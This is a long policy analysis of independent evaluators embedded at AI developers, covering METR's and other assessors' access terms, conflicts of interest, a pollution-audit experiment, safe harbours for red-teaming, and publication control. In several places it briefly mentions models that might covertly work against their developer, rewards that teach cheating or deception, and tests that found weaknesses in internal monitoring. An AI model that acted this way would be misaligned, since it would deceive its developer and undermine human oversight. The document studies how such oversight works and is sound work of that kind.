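A review that METR published five days after the announcement, but had agreed to do under the older terms, shows how much had changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but could not check its facts against the company's systems. Anthropic could also have stopped publication, although it removed nothing.

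Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wanted more than this. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. The company hopes this will close the gap between what it and the evaluators understand about its systems.

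METR can question Anthropic but cannot penalise it. Accountability therefore also depends on customers and legislators, who can penalise the company but rely on what METR is free to publish.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture, whose role is paid. It has begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Embedded work is hard to repeat because other laboratories cannot read the same internal records.

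### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes general protocols for matters such as staff conversations and disputes. Each assessor has its own subject. The table compares the four arrangements with METR's at Anthropic. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

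| Reviewer and company | Scope | Systems reachable | Staff contact | Duration | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Team works in Anthropic's offices | Continuing since October 2026 | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them |
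| Apollo at OpenAI (six people) | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI | Four months | OpenAI's general protocol; Apollo can publish how limits affected its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with full chain of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | On site; the listed terms include no staff interviews | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly |
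| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general protocol | First phase covers one training run | OpenAI's general protocol |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Continuing collaboration | OpenAI's general protocol |

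METR's work at OpenAI examines reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. A badly designed reward can teach the model to cheat, so the training run is a sensible place to look for the origins of misbehaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run and will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring.

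Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that tough testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. It will publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three.

Selected records support some of these claims better than others. If Apollo finds a reward that favours deception, the finding is useful even when Apollo saw only part of the training data. The claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use is much harder to support, because a single example would disprove it. Confirming it requires records of nearly all internal use and a reliable way to search them.

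Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is closer to supplementation than to confirmation, because Goodfire lends the company expertise. That may make models safer, but it should not count as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

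Under Transluce's terms, its staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models. This partly defeats the purpose of embedding, because internal use before release is one of the main reasons for having reviewers inside a company. The public will hear least about the models that only insiders could examine. The full findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question executives about a bad result, so they at least reach someone besides the people who ran the project.

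### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is greater than outside evaluators have generally had, but not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff message one another. Von Arx argued that talking to employees matters because it shows reviewers what they have overlooked.

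Access to Slack would also be valuable, because messages may show who objected to a decision and which test somebody skipped, details that a formal record of the decision can leave out. Messages also contain personal matters and trade secrets, so a company has grounds for refusing unlimited access. Supervised searches of the relevant teams' channels might give reviewers most of what they need while keeping most of the sensitive material private.

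The rules on conversations are more troubling. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before the two discuss anything of substance. Employees who want to warn the assessors about a manager would therefore risk the company finding out before the assessors hear the details, and many would probably keep quiet.

Apollo also has difficulty using what approved staff tell it, because it may publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. If it had no access to the logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects both the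 company and readers from rumours and misunderstandings, but it works well only if the assessors can get the records they need to check what they hear.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilot and calls the chosen assessors credible. But he considers Altman's commitment unmet, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. This looks to him like a retreat to a weaker commitment, though he hopes the pilot will lead to more.

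OpenAI explained its terms by telling NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

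A trial period is a sensible way to begin something this new, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. The argument that standards were missing is weaker, because the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and AEF-1 was already in use. OpenAI could have started from those terms, even if it thought them too demanding.

The pilot is still an improvement on OpenAI's 2025 contracts, under which assessors needed the company's approval to publish anything. Under the new terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo calls its freedom to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. It has already used this freedom to say that OpenAI had narrowed the project, according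 to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, published on 4 December. Nightingale researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

### Other developers

The heads of three other large developers have called for embedded evaluation. The Forum's letter cites posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI, alongside those of Amodei and Altman, but none from Meta.

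Google and Meta have at least let outsiders study their internal agents, in METR's pilot early in 2026. Apollo also ran the usual kind of review, a test of a particular model, on Meta's Muse Spark in May and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October. These reviews were useful, but they did not give anyone an ongoing position inside either company. Google, Meta and xAI promised under the White House Accord to work with external auditors or evaluators, and they can keep that promise without embedding anyone.

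OpenAI's access terms appeared nine weeks after Altman's promise and were considerably narrower. A chief executive's post is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do. It would be better to wait for the access terms before assessing a similar promise from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI.

### Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Presence matters because a supervisor who spends months inside a bank learns which reports its managers trust and which they ignore, and can notice a risk in time to deal with it. People also compare AI reviewers to nuclear inspectors.

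Reviewers who work inside AI companies don't have legal powers comparable to those of bank examiners or nuclear inspectors. In the United States, federal examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. They have a legal right to inspect the bank's books and question its officers, and the bank cannot remove them for reaching conclusions it dislikes. Their agency can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice. A government can expel nuclear inspectors, as North Korea did in 2009, but the International Atomic Energy Agency can then report that government to the United Nations Security Council.

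*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there at will. Gyges also thinks the team is too small, and too close socially to the people it reviews, to be a meaningful check, and suspects that the proposal may help Anthropic avoid real oversight.

The point about authority is correct, and it applies equally to OpenAI's assessors. The evidence does not fully support the suspicion, however. METR can publish a risk analysis that Anthropic does not like, and ending the arrangement after a critical report would attract attention. This gives METR some influence, though much less than a regulator has, and only if customers, journalists or legislators care enough to respond. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily towards them, but does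 not present these voluntary steps as a substitute for law.

Bank examiners can also compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, whereas AI reviewers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a new law could not quickly give them one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", partly because companies seldom make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. OpenAI's plan to have assessors test the individual claims in its safety cases is a step towards fixing this. Until reviewers agree on what evidence would support such claims, much of an embedded evaluator's report will rest on judgement, so readers will need to see as much of the underlying evidence as possible.

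## Who chooses, pays and protects the reviewer

Readers have to trust a reviewer whose conclusions rest on judgement. That trust is harder to give when the company under review chose the reviewer, pays for the work or can end the reviewer's access. A reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to soften bad findings, and a company that wants a clean report has a reason to hire a reviewer known to be lenient. The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed how half of the factories got their pollution auditors and compared them with the rest.

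### The Gujarat experiment

A 1996 court ruling required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to send the state regulator an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its wastewater and smoke. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. So it appears that many auditors were skipping measurements and making up numbers.

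The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
3. They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
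4. In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The repeat measurements, called back-checks, made regular cheating risky. If the engineers picked readings independently, an auditor who invented ten had an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once also reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using more honest firms.

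The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. These plants had the most to lose from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Some false reporting continued. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure how much each one contributed.

### What carries over to AI

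The Gujarat plants risked closure if they submitted no audit, so many wanted the cheapest document the regulator would accept. A developer that volunteers for review usually wants customers to believe the result, so it may prefer a strict reviewer. This difference is shrinking because companies that have promised the White House they will hire auditors now need one whether or not they want scrutiny, which makes a lenient auditor more attractive.

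Back-checks are also easier in a factory than in an AI review. Two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. A second AI evaluator could rerun a fifth of another's tests on the same checkpoint, but not a judgement that a company's monitoring is good enough. A biased AI reviewer would also have little need to invent numbers, because they could choose easier tests or write a milder summary instead.

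Emissions fell because the regulator could punish polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants. AI reviewers seldom report to anyone with that power, so better incentives might make their reports more honest without making the models safer.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply in other sectors, and nobody should expect the same 80% improvement in AI reviews. But wherever the client picks and pays the reviewer, the reviewer has an incentive to please the client. Auditors in Gujarat acted on that incentive by filing false reports, even though they could lose their licences for it.

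### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, the day the AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions for embedded evaluators, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators in Anthropic's offices. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

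Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's openness about this helps readers see the conflict of interest but does not reduce it.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may create a larger conflict than the fee. According to Anthropic, Accenture is the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the two companies have a joint business group involving about 30,000 Accenture staff. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) describes the plan as training 30,000 consultants to increase the use of Claude, and notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. Accenture therefore earns money when businesses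 adopt the model it is evaluating, and a finding that Claude is unsafe could hurt its sales.

American law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. The Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out other significant business between an evaluator and the company it evaluates, so Accenture would not meet them. Anthropic's own standard is looser. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may meet the requirement not to depend on Anthropic and still have a strong interest in the result.

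Accenture can supply more people than a small non-profit can, and it knows how large organisations use AI in practice. These are good reasons to employ it as a tester. But when its findings are favourable, readers should look for confirmation from a reviewer that does not sell Claude.

### METR's funding and social ties

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has tried to avoid this problem by refusing money from frontier AI companies. METR acknowledges, however, that companies have given it, for free, model access and tokens that customers pay for, and that it uses these for evaluations, research and engineering.

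Gyges objects that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. This is unconvincing for the tokens used in evaluations, because a reviewer cannot test a model without using it. Free tokens for METR's other research are closer to a subsidy, and a published estimate of their value would help readers decide how much the subsidy matters.

Gyges also traces some of METR's funding back to investors in Anthropic who are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large charity. The charity funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the charity intended the money for METR all along, but admits having no proof. The charity's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

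Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds a similar pattern among the Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and applies a test from METR's own policy of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to chart these connections and invites corrections, so individual links need checking.

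Many outsiders would probably trust the evaluators less. But a donor two steps removed from an evaluator cannot easily order a favourable finding, and METR has published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring. Shared funding is more likely to affect which dangers evaluators study. A donor who worries mainly about AI escaping human control will pay for work on that, and may leave discrimination or fraud to others. Readers would not notice this bias from any single report.

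Personal ties are a more direct problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

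AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is a serious point, because someone who has trained a large model knows where to look for problems. Gyges puts METR's entire staff at about 35, and a rule excluding everyone with friends at an AI company would leave very few reviewers. But the shortage only explains why the conflicts of interest exist. It is a reason to disclose them in detail and give the final say to the people with the fewest ties.

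Gyges criticizes METR for not correcting Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. METR had previously said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. Its position inside Anthropic is now much stronger, so a new statement of what it can and cannot guarantee would be useful.

### Former employers, job offers and rival companies

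AEF-1, the standard that several evaluators have adopted, has conflict-of-interest rules. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules leave large gaps. For example, one checklist question is whether anyone on the evaluation team currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. A person who left the developer last month, or is negotiating to join it next month, can truthfully answer no.

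Bak-Coleman gives three examples of reviewers with ties to the company under review. One evaluator on a METR assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but METR still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the recent job. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card.

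None of this shows that the evaluators changed their findings. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures of the job talks, so METR had not hidden them. The fault is in the checklist, where an answer can be reassuring while the important fact appears elsewhere. Scientific journals ask for more disclosure. *PNAS*, for instance, treats competing interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission as relevant.

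AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, though it bars the developer under review from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from serving as an assessor. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

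A reviewer funded by a developer's rival could be too harsh, or could help the rival learn the developer's secrets. Curi reports that Elon Musk has proposed having American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which raises the same problem. These reviewers would have no reason to be lenient and several reasons to exaggerate flaws. Two American heart associations manage competing interests by letting an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. AI evaluators could copy this rule to keep the expert's knowledge while limiting their influence.

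### Losing access, being sued and the OpenAI dismissals

A reviewer that takes no money from a company may still depend on it for access to its models. Bak-Coleman lists future access among the pressures that AEF-1 cannot address. Even without a threat, an evaluator that specialises in unreleased models knows that a company could deny it access after a harsh report. Its donors may also lose interest if it has nothing to examine.

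The Evaluator Forum wants companies to promise not to retaliate. Such a promise is hard to enforce, because a company can give another reason for not renewing an agreement. A fixed term of several years would help, as would requiring the company to publish its reasons for ending an agreement early. The reviewer could then publish at least a few critical reports before the agreement came up for renewal.

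A lawsuit can be costly for a small reviewer even if it fails. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical research about hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, after the non-profit had spent months defending itself. An AI evaluator with a few dozen staff would have reason to worry about a similar suit, particularly if it had signed a vague confidentiality agreement.

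Reviewers also depend on employees who explain the company's systems to them, and those employees have more to lose than the reviewers do. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for its outside investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

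OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company also denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

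The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and he says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to a news outlet.

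Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. A company is entitled to protect secrets, and an employee who helps a reviewer can still break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI's vagueness about the reasons leaves other staff unsure which conversations are safe, so the cautious ones will tell reviewers less. The letter describes current employees as already afraid to speak.

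The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors' access. The work continued. On 22 October METR published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several. In November METR also joined OpenAI's programme of embedded assessors. The terms of that programme are narrow, so the fear about restricted access looks better founded, but no public evidence connects those terms to the dismissals.

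A written list of what staff may share with each reviewer would prevent some disputes over whether an employee told a reviewer too much. For the rest, a board committee or an outside arbitrator could hear the case before the company dismissed a reviewer's main contact, because managers whose work is under review should not be the only judges.

### Testing without an invitation

Some reviewers, without asking for permission, open an ordinary account or download the weights of an open model, and publish what they find. The developer did not choose them, does not pay them and has no contract that lets it edit their report. They can also study questions that no company would commission, such as whether its chatbot does worse than a rival's.

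Users of a closed model need an account, and the company can close it. Red-teaming researchers have to try to defeat a model's safeguards, which terms of service often forbid. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was documenting how closely its images could resemble scenes from films.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal part is a promise not to sue researchers who test a product in good faith and follow the rules for reporting faults. The technical part protects these researchers' accounts from suspension. A company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal from their prompts, so they suggested that universities or another trusted body could vouch for researchers. Researchers who lost an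 account would get an explanation and a chance to appeal.

Two companies moved in this direction early. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security researchers to cover academic research on model safety. Cohere began to permit adversarial testing by people who disclosed the faults they found. Legal permission is less useful if an automated system still suspends the researcher's account, so preventing those suspensions matters as much as granting permission.

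A company's promise also binds only that company. Copyright owners could still sue, and prosecutors could still bring charges. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to use the main federal anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. It is less clear whether that policy protects someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous medical advice, since neither is a security flaw in the usual sense.

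The strongest objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Requiring researchers to register in advance would make this harder, but it would exclude people without a university or a known employer, who find many faults. A company could protect the accounts of registered researchers and promise not to sue anyone who reports a fault responsibly. It could then still block a suspicious account without threatening an honest amateur with a lawsuit.

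Gray Swan controls what its tracker publishes and has promised to publish every result, so developers cannot opt out as they could with MLCommons. But Gray Swan is a security business and may want to sell to the developers it ranks. Like other testers who rely on public access, it cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally.

### Comparing the remedies

Uninvited testing can therefore supplement reviews inside companies but cannot replace them. Several remedies could reduce the conflict of interest in those reviews, but none would eliminate it.

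| Remedy | What it would reduce | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing the client's fee | The company's power to choose the reviewer and end access |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient reviewer | The company's control over what the reviewer sees |
| Rotation | Loyalty that grows over years of working together | The wish to be hired by the next company |
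| Accreditation | Incompetent or fraudulent reviewers | The incentives of competent ones |
| Cooling-off periods | Loyalty to a former employer and hopes of a job | Friendships and shared funders |
| Random back-checks | False or careless test results | Bias in the choice of tests and in judgements |

When the Gujarat experiment began, the rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and renew their certification every two years. False reports were still common. The three-year limit did not help much because an auditor known for leniency could find another plant, and certification did not help because the regulator rarely checked the reports.

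Rotation may be more useful for embedded evaluators, who share offices with the people they assess. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Moving individual evaluators after a year or two would lose less knowledge of the company's systems than replacing the whole organisation, which would lose months of learning.

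Pooled funding would be affordable. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second level of assurance would cost $1 million or more. Four such audits a year for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost at least $24 million. By comparison, Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. The difficulty is getting rivals to agree on who contributes and who controls the fund. If the companies appointed its managers, they would still be collectively choosing their reviewers.

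Having someone other than the company choose the reviewer therefore matters more than who pays. There are so few qualified evaluators that a random draw might pick from only three or four names, but even that would stop a company from choosing the most lenient. Companies could reject one name for a stated reason, such as a security concern or a tie to a competitor. The Evaluator Forum would be a poor choice to run the draw, since its members would be competing for the work. A government body could run it if it were independent of the companies too.

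The remedies also depend on one another. Duflo and colleagues note that a plant could undermine fixed pay with side payments if nobody checked the auditor's work. Back-checks alone would give only weak incentives if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. And a randomly assigned auditor might skip measurements if the fee did not cover them. For AI, the most promising combination is assignment by an independent body, a fixed fee from a pool, and a second evaluator who reruns a random sample of the tests. Companies could try this now on ordinary model tests, which need less access than an embedded review and can be repeated by others.

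Cooling-off periods need more caution. A four-year ban on reviewing a former employer, modelled on the journal rule, would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. A shorter ban of perhaps a year, followed by full disclosure and no vote on the conclusions, would keep most of their knowledge available. The rule on future jobs can be stricter because the field would lose less expertise. An evaluator who starts talking to a company about a job should leave the review of that company the same day.

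## What the public gets to read

Even when a reviewer has no conflicts of interest, readers can be left uninformed if the developer decides what may be published. Most people never see the reviewer's notes or the internal records behind them. They see a report that the developer has usually read first, a paragraph in a system card, or nothing.

### From the reviewer's notes to publication

Suppose a reviewer finds that a company's monitoring software misses some of what its AI agents do. The finding goes through several steps before the public can read about it. Contracts differ on who controls each step, but the usual arrangement is as follows.

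| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The reviewer writes up the evidence and a conclusion | Reviewer |
| Factual check | The developer points out errors and unclear passages | Reviewer, unless the developer can veto the whole text |
| Redaction | The developer removes confidential material, or asks the reviewer to | Developer, within any limits in the contract |
| Time to fix | The developer repairs the fault before attackers can read about it | Developer, until an agreed deadline |
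| Separate report | The reviewer publishes under its own name | Reviewer, subject to redactions and any veto |
| System card | The developer summarises the finding in its own document | Developer |
| No publication | The finding stays between the two sides | Whoever can block publication |

A company's factual check can improve a report. After Anthropic commented on their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology, but changed no conclusions. But a reviewer who knows the company can block the whole report may soften the draft before sending it, and readers would have no way to notice.

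The public can read about the same review from both the reviewer and the developer. METR published its own report on GPT-5, and OpenAI described METR's work in a subsection of the system card. Sato, a METR staff member, noted that the card was clearer than METR's report about which version of the model METR had tested. Readers can catch omissions like this one by comparing the two accounts. The public might never have learned about METR's earliest work, on GPT-4 and Claude, because, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, confidentiality agreements covered all of it and METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

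Reviewers have since published sharp criticism. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

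Anthropic also withheld evidence from its February report without blacking it out, by summarising internal test suites, monitoring and the staff survey instead of publishing them. METR states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether these omissions were appropriate. A reader who looks only for marked redactions will therefore underestimate how much a company has withheld.

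### The Reuters investigation

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed.

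The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. This might prevent some leaks, but it would also show the company which problems the evaluators were pursuing. Another idea was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A large evaluation organisation could assign separate teams if the rule applied to individuals, but a rule covering whole organisations would have prevented METR from working at both Anthropic and OpenAI in November.

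Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its work. It said that reviewers it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and reviewers can disclose any large cuts.

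In these answers, Anthropic confirmed part of the story by acknowledging that it has the right to approve new firms' reports. A new firm may well misread a model's results, but a factual check would catch most of these mistakes without giving the company a veto. Treating new firms differently also affects who becomes an established reviewer, because a firm whose first reports need Anthropic's approval has a reason to keep them mild until it earns better terms.

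Anthropic's account of established reviewers is also hard to reconcile with its contract for the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, but Anthropic could still veto this review, which METR published a week after the Reuters story. Anthropic may have been describing its newer terms, or it may have been describing its practice, since it did not use the veto. A reviewer would be safer if the contract included the promise.

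Amodei's pledge also covered only "key findings", so a company could technically keep it while removing the evidence behind those findings. METR's next report on Anthropic was a test of how much such removals matter.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November 2026. It examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI doing research and development (R&D). The second question matters because AI that speeds up AI research could produce a better successor sooner, and that successor could speed up the research further.

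The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before Anthropic announced METR's embedded team. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR did not ask to run the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's own records of their scores.

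The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions, about how task difficulty is distributed, for example, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others.

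METR also weighed evidence beyond the benchmarks. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified" tasks, whose results a computer can grade, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Progress on messier work, such as choosing which experiment to run, may have been slower.

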